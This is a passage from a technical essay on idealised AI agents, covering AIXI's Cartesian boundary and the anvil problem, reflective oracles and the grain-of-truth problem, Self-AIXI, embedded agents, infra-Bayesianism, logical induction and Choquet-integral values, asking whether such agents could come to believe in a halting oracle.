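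Enlarging the class of environments doesn't automatically help. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. If we add AIXI to the class, the agent that plans with the larger class is a new agent, which that class may also leave out. The same difficulty arises with only one agent, because a world in which a robot runs AIXI contains AIXI.

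### The boundary between agent and environment

AIXI's definition puts the agent outside the world, since no program in its mixture has to model where the actions come from. Critics call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the body.

The critics' best-known example is the anvil problem. Suppose we run a close approximation of AIXI on a computer inside a robot, and the robot can drop an anvil on that computer. None of the agent's hypotheses describes the computer as the source of the agent's actions. The critics conclude that the robot might drop the anvil just to see what happens, because it cannot represent the destruction of its own machinery.

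AIXI's hypothesis class includes environments that stop sending percepts after an anvil falls on its computer, and others that send a black picture and zero reward forever. If AIXI came to believe either hypothesis, it would leave the anvil alone. But it cannot reach that belief by reasoning that its decisions depend on the computer, as a person can reason that her thoughts depend on her brain. It has to generalise from past percepts, such as a camera image that went dark after a knock. Other learners can also fail to recognise a danger they have never met, but they may be able to work out why it would kill them.

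AIXI can cope with damage that leaves it running. Suppose that from step 718, a fault makes the robot raise its right arm whenever AIXI chooses to raise the left. A program can make this swap, so the faulty robot is another environment in the class. AIXI will learn that the command that used to move the left arm now moves the right one.

Wyeth accepts that the boundary is unrealistic but expects a small modification of AIXI to overcome the problem. If someone tampers with the robot and AIXI sees it do things AIXI would not have chosen, AIXI can learn that the world affects how well the robot obeys. He thinks this might be enough for approximations of a slightly extended AIXI to look after their own hardware. He also points out that people survived for thousands of years as dualists before discovering neuroscience. Evolution gave them pain, which protects a body even if its owner has no theory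 of how body and mind connect.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the opposite worry. A robot running AIXI might learn enough physics to see that its computer produces its actions, conclude that its choices make no difference, and start behaving erratically. Wyeth replies that AIXI receives its own actions as free input. A hypothesis that simply reads them is always shorter than one that also derives them from the physics of the computer, so AIXI would never conclude that its choices make no difference. This answers Christiano's worry but also confirms the dualism, because AIXI always gives more weight to the shorter hypothesis than to the true account of where its actions come from.

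### An oracle that answers questions about itself

An agent can believe in a world that contains its equals only if its hypothesis class includes agents that use that same class. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed the reflective oracle, which makes this possible. Like a halting oracle, it answers questions about programs, but those programs can call the reflective oracle itself.

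A question to the oracle consists of a program $T$ that can toss coins, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

Programs that may run forever need a further rule. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle then picks a number $q$ from 0.5 to 0.7 and answers every question about $T$ as if it output 1 with probability $q$. You can find $q$ to any accuracy by asking how it compares with one half, then with a quarter or three quarters, and so on.

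The obvious way to try to break such an oracle is to use the trick from the halting proof. Let $T$ be a program that queries the oracle about whether $T$ itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always returned "yes", $T$ would always output 0, so "yes" would be wrong. If it always returned "no", $T$ would always output 1, so "no" would be wrong.

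Suppose the oracle answers "yes" with probability $r$, so that $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r$ is less than one half, $1-r$ is greater than one half, and the rules require the oracle to always say "yes", which contradicts the choice of $r$. If $r$ is greater than one half, the rules require it to always say "no", again a contradiction. If $r$ is exactly one half, $T$ outputs 1 with probability one half, and the rules allow any answer. The oracle must therefore answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability.

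Other versions of the trick fail in the same way. If $T$ queries the oracle about 0.7 instead of one half, the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.3, which makes the true probability 0.7. If $T$ repeats the original query 101 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer, its chance of outputting 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as $r$ rises, so it equals one half for some $r$. A halting oracle cannot avoid the contradiction this way because it must give a definite answer to every question.

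The oracle also needs answers to all questions at once, and changing one of them may change what many other programs do. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, prove that a consistent set of answers exists. Imagine a table that lists how often the oracle says "yes" to each question, along with a probability of outputting 1 for each program at each stage of its run. Any table determines which revised tables are acceptable:

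- A program that has just output 1 gets probability 1, and one that has just output 0 gets 0.
- A program about to toss a coin gets the average of the probabilities listed for its two possible next stages. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average uses the listed chance of each answer.
- The answer to a question is "yes" if the listed probability is above $p$, "no" if it is below, and anything if the two are equal.

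A table that is an acceptable revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. The oracle is free to choose $q$ because a program stuck in a loop can have any probability, provided that the probability is the same at every stage. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists under certain conditions. One condition is that any mixture of two acceptable revisions is also acceptable. This condition would fail if the oracle could not answer at random, because a mixture of "yes" and "no" would not be an answer.

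The theorem gives no method for finding the table, but Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure considers the first $k$ questions and tries answers whose probabilities are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs for $k$ steps and rejects any set of answers that the results already contradict. Then it extends a surviving set to $k+1$ questions, and goes back if it reaches a dead end. Each stage has finitely many candidates, and because a reflective oracle exists, some path never reaches a dead end. The procedure therefore revises each choice only finitely many times, so the answers converge.

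### Agents that can expect each other

Game theorists had been looking for a class of this kind since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who play the same game repeatedly. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. The problem was to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

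Small examples are easy to find. One, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed step or until the other player defects, then defect from then on. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, one of them is a best response. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class. Adding that response changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best responses again.

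Leike and colleagues solved the problem by using the class of all environments that a program can produce with coin flips and one fixed reflective oracle. This class includes every computable environment that keeps sending percepts. It also includes a universal mixture over all its own members, because the oracle supplies the probability that would otherwise be lost when programs fail to finish.

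The agent can also use the oracle to choose the best action. Suppose the left lever is worth 0.6 and the right lever 0.5. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(1 + 0.6 - 0.5) = 0.55$ and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. The answer is "yes", so the agent pulls left. If the levers are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, but either lever will do. Ties were one of the two reasons why AIXI is harder to compute than its mixture, and here a single question to the oracle resolves them. The agent is now a program with access to the oracle, so its hypothesis class includes computable games that contain the agent. Leike notes that this works for every lower semicomputable prior over the class.

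In matching pennies, a player who expects heads exactly half the time is indifferent between heads and tails, so the oracle can choose for it at random. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such a balance is almost impossible, because adding a tiny random amount to each payoff makes the probability of an exact tie zero. Rational players would then never randomise, so they could not reach this equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class allows only payoffs that a program with the oracle can produce, not arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's freedom to fill in missing probability can also make the two values exactly equal.

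Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in games whose rules are known. The game must be computable and repeat forever, each player must know its own payoffs and see what the others do, and all players must use the same reflective oracle. The 2016 paper had claimed a similar result, but Wyeth and colleagues say that neither the statement nor the proof was fully correct. They also extend the theory to players with any finite sets of actions.

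If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while its opponent always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the time but could win every time by always showing heads. The opponent, which wins the other third, could also do better. Neither changes, because each has a prior like the one in the lever example, under which departing from its routine probably means zero reward forever.

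Thompson sampling solves this problem, as it did for a single agent. If every player in a computable game uses it, the probability that a given player is within any given margin of its best response approaches 1. The players don't need to know the game or even that other players exist, and the game doesn't have to repeat. The proof requires prior weights that a program with the oracle can calculate and that sum to exactly 1, which rules out the usual Solomonoff weights. The result covers only situations the players actually reach, since they may never learn what would have happened in others. With a suitable reflective oracle, these strategies are limit computable, so they meet Leike and Hutter's standard for an ideal.

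The shared oracle is the hardest assumption to defend. Reflective oracles differ in how they break ties and fill in missing probabilities, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see why independent players would have the same one. They suggest a shared oracle might be a reasonable model of people who share a culture, or of the parts of a single mind.

### Would a reflective agent believe in the box?

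The obvious way to use a reflective oracle as a halting oracle doesn't work. To test whether a given program halts, we could write a second program that runs it and outputs 1 if it stops, then ask the oracle whether the second program outputs 1 with probability above one half. If the first program halts, the oracle answers "yes". But if the first program runs forever, the second never outputs anything, and the oracle may still answer "yes".

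Leike and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works for every reflective oracle. Their argument also shows that if the reflective oracle is limit computable, the agent's class leaves out the aliens' box. If the class included the box, some program with access to the reflective oracle could correctly answer every halting question. Whether one of the oracle's estimates will ever again move by more than a given amount is a halting question, so we could use those answers to work out how the estimates will settle. A program could therefore calculate the probability that the oracle will say "yes" to a question about that program, and then do the opposite. Because it calculates this probability instead of asking the oracle, it never receives a random answer, and the contradiction returns.

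Other reflective oracles do allow the box. If a program runs forever on every input, an oracle may fill in the missing outputs in any way, including with the correct answers to all halting questions. Wyeth and colleagues show that we can fix such a choice in advance and still find a reflective oracle that agrees with it. An agent with this oracle would give the box some weight, but by the previous argument the oracle could not be limit computable. The agent's prior would still leave out other devices, as every prior does.

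The need to reason about equally capable agents justifies adding some uncomputable environments to AIXI's class, but it doesn't settle Dai's question, because we can add those agents and still choose whether to add the box.

### Predicting one's own actions

Reflective oracles let an agent believe in its opponents, but they do not by themselves remove the boundary around the agent. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, goes part of the way by treating its own future actions as something to predict. It has AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture, $\zeta$ (zeta), over policies it might turn out to follow. Its choice is

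$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h\,a)$$

where $h$ is the history so far. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value if its later actions follow $\zeta$. AIXI, by contrast, assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, so it has to search through all possible plans.

This shortcut can fail. Suppose an agent considers only the next two rewards. The right lever always pays 0.3, while the left lever pays nothing on a first pull and 1 if the agent immediately pulls it again. Two left pulls bring 1 in total and two right pulls bring 0.6, so AIXI pulls left. Now suppose that Self-AIXI assigns a 90 per cent probability to its next pull being on the right, whatever happens. Pulling left now is worth $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$, and pulling right is worth $0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.57$, so it pulls right. Its prediction about itself is wrong, because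 after a left pull it would find a second left pull better and pull left again. But it never pulls left, so it may never discover the mistake.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI would come to behave like AIXI if its predictions about untried actions were reasonable and its own policy was among those it considered. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to find a class that meets the second condition. The first condition doesn't always hold. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for some universal machines and some computable environments, Self-AIXI never converges on the best response to its beliefs. The same is true of any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on self-prediction after that. Agents that plan further and further ahead over time avoid the problem.

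Self-AIXI's second mixture adds hypotheses about the agent but none about the world. If Self-AIXI uses AIXI's class of environments, it gives no weight to a halting oracle. If it uses a reflective class, whether a halting oracle gets any weight again depends on which reflective oracle is used.

### Agent and environment as one program

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the boundary between agent and environment. Each of its agent's hypotheses is a single program for the whole universe, which outputs the agent's actions and percepts in turn. The agent's own actions are therefore evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents.

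An embedded agent can play differently from AIXI against a copy of itself. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. AIXI treats its action as an input that reveals nothing about the copy's simultaneous move. If it thinks the copy will cooperate with probability $c$, cooperating is worth $3c$ and defecting is worth $1 + 4c$, so it always defects. An embedded agent that is 90 per cent sure the copy will make the same move as it does values cooperating at $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ and defecting at $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$, so it cooperates.

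Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, while causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, which don't include the copy's choice. The paper defends the evidential view, and argues from Occam's razor that agents should expect to resemble each other. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000. A prior that favours short programs therefore favours universes whose agents are similar. This is a good reason to expect the agents' choices to be correlated, but a causal decision theorist could accept it and still defect.

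The embedded agent can also represent its own destruction more naturally than AIXI can. One of its hypotheses might be a program that simulates the robot's computer, prints the actions the computer produces, and stops when the anvil lands on it. The paper treats the probability lost when such programs stop as the chance that the universe, with the agent in it, ceases to exist. A reflective oracle would prevent this by supplying further actions and percepts, although a program could still represent destruction by printing a special symbol for "nothing" forever.

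Partly for this reason, the paper introduces a second kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about a universal mixture of all the programs that can consult it, rather than about single programs. For example, it can answer whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above $p$ of being 1. Like Solomonoff's theory, it leaves missing probability unassigned. However, all agents must share the same prior, and before each bit of output a program must set a limit on how many questions it will ask. The agents can therefore only approximate the best plan over a limited number of steps, though they can lengthen their plans and improve their accuracy over time.

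Both versions include every computable universe, and universes in which the agents themselves play computable games. With a reflective oracle, whether the class includes the box depends on the choice of oracle, as before. With the universal inductor, it is harder to tell. Anyone who knew the exact value of $M(1)$ could solve the halting problem by approximating it from below, and the same method seems to work with the inductor's probabilities for someone who can ask unlimited questions. The limit on questions blocks this method, because nobody can say in advance how long the approximation will take. Another method might still work, so this doesn't prove that the class excludes the box. But the paper treats every universe beyond the computable ones as a drawback, acceptable only if the agents need it to reason about themselves and each other. They do not need the box for that.

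## Can an ideal agent do without a true hypothesis?

Broader priors and reflective oracles are both attempts to get the truth into the agent's hypothesis class. Every prior leaves something out, so another approach is to design an agent that does well even when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that her framework of infra-Bayesianism is meant to deal with this problem. She and Alexander Appel developed it and presented it in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

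### Hypotheses that leave questions open

A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, which can pin down some observations and leave others open. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set $H$, and picks the policy for which this figure is highest:

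$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{p \in H}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{p}[\text{total reward}]$$

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the host, Daniel Filan, brings up a hypothesis that covers the even-numbered bits in a series and leaves the odd-numbered ones open. Suppose the even bits are always 1. Before each bit, the agent can bet on 0, bet on 1 or pass. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays nothing, and passing pays 0.4. The agent cannot randomize its choices.

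At even steps, every distribution in the set makes 1 certain, so betting on 1 is worth 1. At odd steps, some distributions make 0 certain and others make 1 certain. Either bet is therefore worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent passes. It averages 0.7 per step, whatever produces the bits at odd steps.

Filan asked what we would lose by averaging over the set instead. Kosoy first answered that it is unclear what such an average would mean in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Even when we can pick an average, it may serve the agent badly. One natural choice treats each odd bit as a fair coin toss, which makes a bet worth 0.5, so the agent might bet on 1 at every odd step. If the odd bits are always 0, it wins nothing on them. It never learns to stop, because it treats the tosses as independent, and its average winnings fall to 0.5.

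If the odd bits are the halting sequence, as given by the aliens' box, AIXI has no true hypothesis, but the infra-Bayesian agent has one. Its set contains every distribution over the odd bits, including the one that gives the halting sequence probability 1. The set has a short description even though some of its members are uncomputable.

AIXI would still win more in this game. It makes few errors on a long run of halting answers, so it would soon win nearly all of its bets on the odd bits, while an agent with only the open hypothesis would keep declining to bet on them. An infra-Bayesian can also include AIXI's hypotheses, as one-member sets, and bet on the odd bits if those hypotheses have enough weight. A true hypothesis is therefore less useful than it sounds if it is true only because it leaves so much open.

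### Learning with sets

An infra-Bayesian agent can weight several sets of distributions and learn which sets fit, but applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately can make it abandon its own plans. Suppose someone draws a ball from a bag in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent must choose between a ticket that pays 1 for red or yellow and a ticket that pays 1 for black or yellow. The first guarantees only a $\tfrac13$ chance of winning, because there may be no yellow balls. The second gives a $\tfrac23$ chance whatever the proportions, so the agent chooses it.

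Then the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. By Bayes' rule, the chance of red is now between $\tfrac13$ and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and $\tfrac23$. At worst, the first ticket is worth $\tfrac13$ and the second is worth nothing, so the agent wants to swap, even though both tickets would have paid on yellow.

The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by storing, with each distribution, the reward the agent would have expected in the cases that did not happen. A bag with few black balls has many yellow ones, so what the second ticket would have won on yellow offsets its poor prospects in such a bag. Its total stays at $\tfrac23$, and the agent keeps the ticket.

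### What the worst case guarantees

If the true distribution belongs to the agent's set, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value it calculated. An agent that must still learn which set is right needs a different guarantee. Theorists measure its regret, which is the gap between its total reward over $N$ rounds and the total it could have guaranteed had it known the right set from the start.

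*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies repeated choices between levers whose payoffs follow credal sets. In one special case, its bound on regret over $N$ rounds grows as $D^2\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the dimension of the problem. If $D$ is 3 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound over a million rounds is 9,000, or less than 0.01 per round, and the bound per round keeps shrinking as $N$ grows. Earlier work showed that $D\sqrt{N}$ is possible in this case, so the bound is not the best available.

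The paper left open how to run such algorithms efficiently and how to extend the results to settings where one action affects the next. Appel and Kosoy have since adapted credal sets to reinforcement learning in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents outperform standard learners in the worst case, which they are designed for.

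This kind of regret is a lenient standard. In the betting game, an agent that knows only the open hypothesis has no regret when it passes at every odd step, even though someone with a halting oracle would win at every one of those steps.

The most common objection to infra-Bayesianism is that it makes agents too cautious. Suppose a correct bet on an odd bit paid 1,000 and passing paid 0.01. The agent with the open hypothesis would still pass, even after a million odd bits had all been 1. A hypothesis can also leave so much open that it gives no guidance. If it allows for a meteor that destroys everything whatever the agent does, every action has the same worst case. Giving the meteor a fixed probability of one in a million restores guidance, because the meteor then lowers the value of every action equally.

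Supporters reply that considering the worst case is a way to prove lower bounds on how well an agent will do, and doesn't mean expecting the worst. This describes the mathematics fairly, but an agent that maximises the lower bound still turns down the bet. How much it loses by being cautious depends on which questions its hypotheses leave open, and someone has to choose the hypotheses, much as someone has to choose AIXI's universal machine.

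### Half a belief in the box

An infra-Bayesian agent can partly restrict the box's answers instead of leaving them entirely open. One of its hypotheses can be the set of all ways of answering in which no "never halts" answer is wrong. A program can enforce this condition by running all programs in parallel and rejecting a way of answering as soon as a program it labels "never halts" does halt. The set doesn't restrict the "halts" answers, so it also contains a useless box that always answers "halts".

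No set that a program can enforce in this way contains only the oracle's answers. If one did, we could settle any halting question by letting the program reject ways of answering until only one answer to that question was left. An infra-Bayesian limited to such sets can therefore cope with an oracle and believe half of what the aliens say about it, but it cannot believe that the box is right about every program. We could add that belief by hand, as a set whose only member is uncomputable, but we could do the same for AIXI.

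### A market in mathematical claims

A perfect Bayesian cannot be uncertain about mathematical facts, including whether a program halts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability make a claim at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard for reasoners who need time to work out such consequences.

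"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. On each day $n$, the market gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1, and a share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. A trader is a rule that issues buy and sell orders every day, and its computing time may grow at most polynomially in $n$.

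To value a trader's holdings on a given day, we consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. Each assignment gives the holdings a value. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values rise without limit but never fall below some fixed loss. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

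Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader bought one share a day. If the theorem appeared on day 100, the trader would have risked at most 50 dollars and would gain 50 cents a day from then on. A market that meets the criterion must therefore raise the price. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable, and the market prices A at 20 cents and B at 30. Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars in total and are together worth at least 10.

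A trader does not need to bet on every sentence. If the even-numbered sentences in some list are all theorems, a trader can buy shares in those and ignore the odd-numbered ones. The market must then learn to price the even-numbered sentences near 1, even if little is known about the others. The market can therefore use a partial pattern without having a complete hypothesis that contains it.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

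Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. The program lists all efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit, and it ignores the orders of any trader that runs over its limit. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than that copy's budget. It then pools all the copies into one fund, where the copy of the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$, so the fund can never lose more than two dollars in total.

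On day $n$, the program sets prices at which the fund's orders can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so the fund's total gain stays below one dollar. If some trader could make unlimited profits with limited losses, the fund would make unlimited profits too, because it always holds a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and the other traders can lose only a limited amount. Since the fund's gain is limited, no trader can exploit the market.

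We still have to show that such prices exist, because the orders and the prices depend on each other. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would be right at every price. The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. So between a price at which a trader buys and a price at which it sells, there must be a price at which it does neither.

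Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once. Suppose we raise the price of each sentence the fund wants to buy and lower the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping all prices between zero and one dollar. The theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the fund buys only sentences priced at one dollar and sells only sentences priced at zero, so it cannot gain. The program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough.

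### Halting claims that nobody can prove

If an efficient program can list machines that all halt, the market's price on day $n$ for "the $n$th machine halts" approaches 1, even if the machines run too long for anyone to wait for them to halt. If the listed machines provably never halt, the price approaches 0.

When a machine never halts but the axioms cannot prove this, the price of "it halts" settles strictly between 0 and 1. The price cannot fall to 0, because a trader with one dollar could then exploit the market. The trader would spend 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would collect an unlimited number of shares for its dollar, and each share might still be worth a dollar because no theorem ever refutes the sentence.

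For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the market's price for "the $n$th such machine halts within $f(n)$ steps" does approach 0.

The same reasoning extends to whole theories. Suppose a program can list a set of sentences that are consistent with the axioms and with one another. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices give a positive probability to all of these sentences being true together. They do not discuss halting oracles, but their theorem applies to the aliens' box. We add new symbols for the box's answers and list the sentences "the box answers 'halts' about program 1 if and only if program 1 halts", the same for program 2, and so on. A program can list these sentences without computing any of the answers, so in the limit the market gives a positive probability to the box being right about every program.

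AIXI's prior gives this claim no weight. It also differs from the limiting prices on complete theories of arithmetic, which assign "true" or "false" to every arithmetical sentence without contradicting the standard axioms. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the limiting prices give positive probability to sequences that encode such theories, while the Solomonoff prior $M$ does not. If $M$ did, a universal machine fed coin flips would have a positive chance of producing a complete theory of arithmetic, which is impossible. The limiting prices also dominate $M$. They are limit computable but cannot be approximated from below, so they meet Leike and Hutter's requirement for an ideal without sharing AIXI's restriction.

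A positive probability can fall well short of a well-founded belief, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that the box's successes would ever raise the probability very far. The theorem also doesn't settle what "halts" means in cases the axioms leave undecided. In some of the theories the market gives weight to, a machine that actually runs forever counts as halting after a "number" of steps larger than any ordinary number, and the axioms cannot rule this out. Part of the probability the market assigns to the box being right may therefore be for a box that is right only in this sense. Conditional prices can account for any finite number of the box's answers, but the proofs do not cover an endless stream of uncomputable answers.

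The criterion also requires very little in the short run. A market would still qualify as a logical inductor if someone set every price to zero on the 23rd day. No computable function can limit how long the market takes to become confident of a theorem, because such a limit would let us determine what is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", and it sets prices but doesn't choose actions. It does better than AIXI as an ideal of belief on the question of the box, but it would need a theory of decision to replace AIXI as an ideal agent.

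### Changing beliefs by thinking

Abram Demski has used logical induction to argue that a rational agent can change its beliefs in ways other than Bayesian updating. He builds on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism. Bayes' rule applies when an agent becomes certain of an observation to which its prior already gave a probability. A mathematician who notices a promising way to prove a conjecture has made no such observation, but she can reasonably become more confident that the conjecture is true.

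The usual defence of Bayes' rule is an argument about betting. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 80 per cent likely if the morning is cloudy, but will lower her estimate to 60 per cent when she sees clouds. For 80 cents, a bookmaker sells her a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, with a refund if the morning is clear. If clouds appear, he buys the bet back for 60 cents and keeps 20 cents. By also placing a small side bet against clouds, he makes a profit whether the morning is cloudy or clear.

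The bookmaker has to know in advance that she will move down. If she had moved up to 90 per cent, buying back the bet would have cost him 10 cents. Nobody can reliably profit from someone's departures from Bayes' rule without being able to predict their direction. Radical probabilists therefore ask only that changes of belief not be predictable in this way.

Logical inductors meet this weaker standard in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between today's price and the market's estimate of a later price shrinks to zero. If the price is 0.5 today and the market's estimate includes an even chance of a rise to 0.9, its average price in the other cases must be close to 0.1. Prices can still change without new evidence about the world, because the market has had more time to compute.

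This matters for the box because a market can recover from a price of zero, while a Bayesian can't raise a probability of zero by updating. In the algorithm, the $k$th trader starts trading only on day $k$, so a new strategy can change prices that earlier traders left alone. But the list of traders is fixed, and it contains only efficient programs. A trader with a halting oracle could buy theorems while they were still cheap and make unlimited profits. The list therefore partly serves as a prior. Demski's argument is a good reason to accept ways of changing one's mind other than Bayesian updating, but the agent still has to start with some assumptions.

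### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

AIXI's own hypotheses can also be treated as credal sets. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* generalises AIXI to maximise any continuous utility function over whole histories instead of a sum of rewards. Without continuity there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

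An agent with a general utility function must interpret the probability that a semimeasure leaves unassigned. If this missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, the utility function must also assign values to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter argue that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance is just as natural. The semimeasure then represents every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

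Suppose a hypothesis assigns probability 0.5 to the next bit being 0 and 0.3 to it being 1, with 0.2 missing. The agent's utility is 1 if the bit is 0 and 3 if it is 1. If the missing 0.2 is a chance of death, and death has utility 0, the expected utility is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1.4$. If the missing 0.2 is ignorance, the probability of a 0 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The worst case puts all the missing probability on 0, which gives $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1.6$.

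The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives this worst-case value directly. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db$$

where $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to a utility of at least $b$. In the example, a utility of at least 1 is certain, which contributes 1. Any level between 1 and 3 has a guaranteed probability of 0.3, which contributes $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. The total is again 1.6.

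When the agent maximises discounted rewards that are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations agree. After a hypothesis stops predicting, the worst possible outcome is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The version of AIXI that counts each reward as it arrives therefore already maximises a worst-case value over credal sets.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices when a reward of 0 is impossible. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a perilous action gives 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If the missing probability is death, always choosing the perilous action has a value of only $\tfrac23$. If it is ignorance,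 the worst possible continuation still gives 1 at every step, so always choosing the perilous action has a value of $\tfrac43$ and the agent prefers it.

With rewards between −1 and 0, the preference reverses. An agent that interprets the missing probability as death at utility 0 has a reason to seek it out, while an agent that interprets it as ignorance has a reason to avoid it, because that agent has to allow for a reward of −1 forever.

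The ignorance interpretation also has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous, never negative and lower semicomputable, then the Choquet value of the best policy is lower semicomputable in every environment of AIXI's class. As a program computes more of the hypotheses' predictions, the utility it can guarantee never falls. Under the death interpretation this can fail, for example with negative rewards, because a longer life may lower the total. The advantage can help to prove that the approximation AIXI*tl* converges, but it doesn't make near-optimal AIXI easier to compute, since Leike and Hutter's result needed only limit-computable values.

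Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, an objection critics also raise against infra-Bayesianism.

An agent that interprets missing probability as ignorance treats the box slightly differently from AIXI. AIXI's class includes a device that answers 1 if a program halts and otherwise never responds. If the missing response could be anything, one possibility is that the device answers 0 whenever a program runs forever, which would make it a halting oracle. The agent can therefore allow for an oracle when it makes its first plans. But the semimeasure gives the answer 0 no probability, so the first 0 from the box reduces this hypothesis's weight to zero. After that, the agent is in the same position as AIXI and never comes to believe that the box is an oracle.

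## Which ideal fits human judgement best?

Dai's criticism of AIXI appeals to human judgement, because it relies on readers agreeing that enough evidence could make a halting oracle credible. An ideal can fit human judgement by agreeing with the judgements people still hold after learning the relevant facts, by describing how people learn, or by guiding a reasoner with limited time. Ordinary arithmetic, for example, agrees with our considered judgements about sums but is a poor description of the mistakes people make when they add.

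### Judgements that survive reflection

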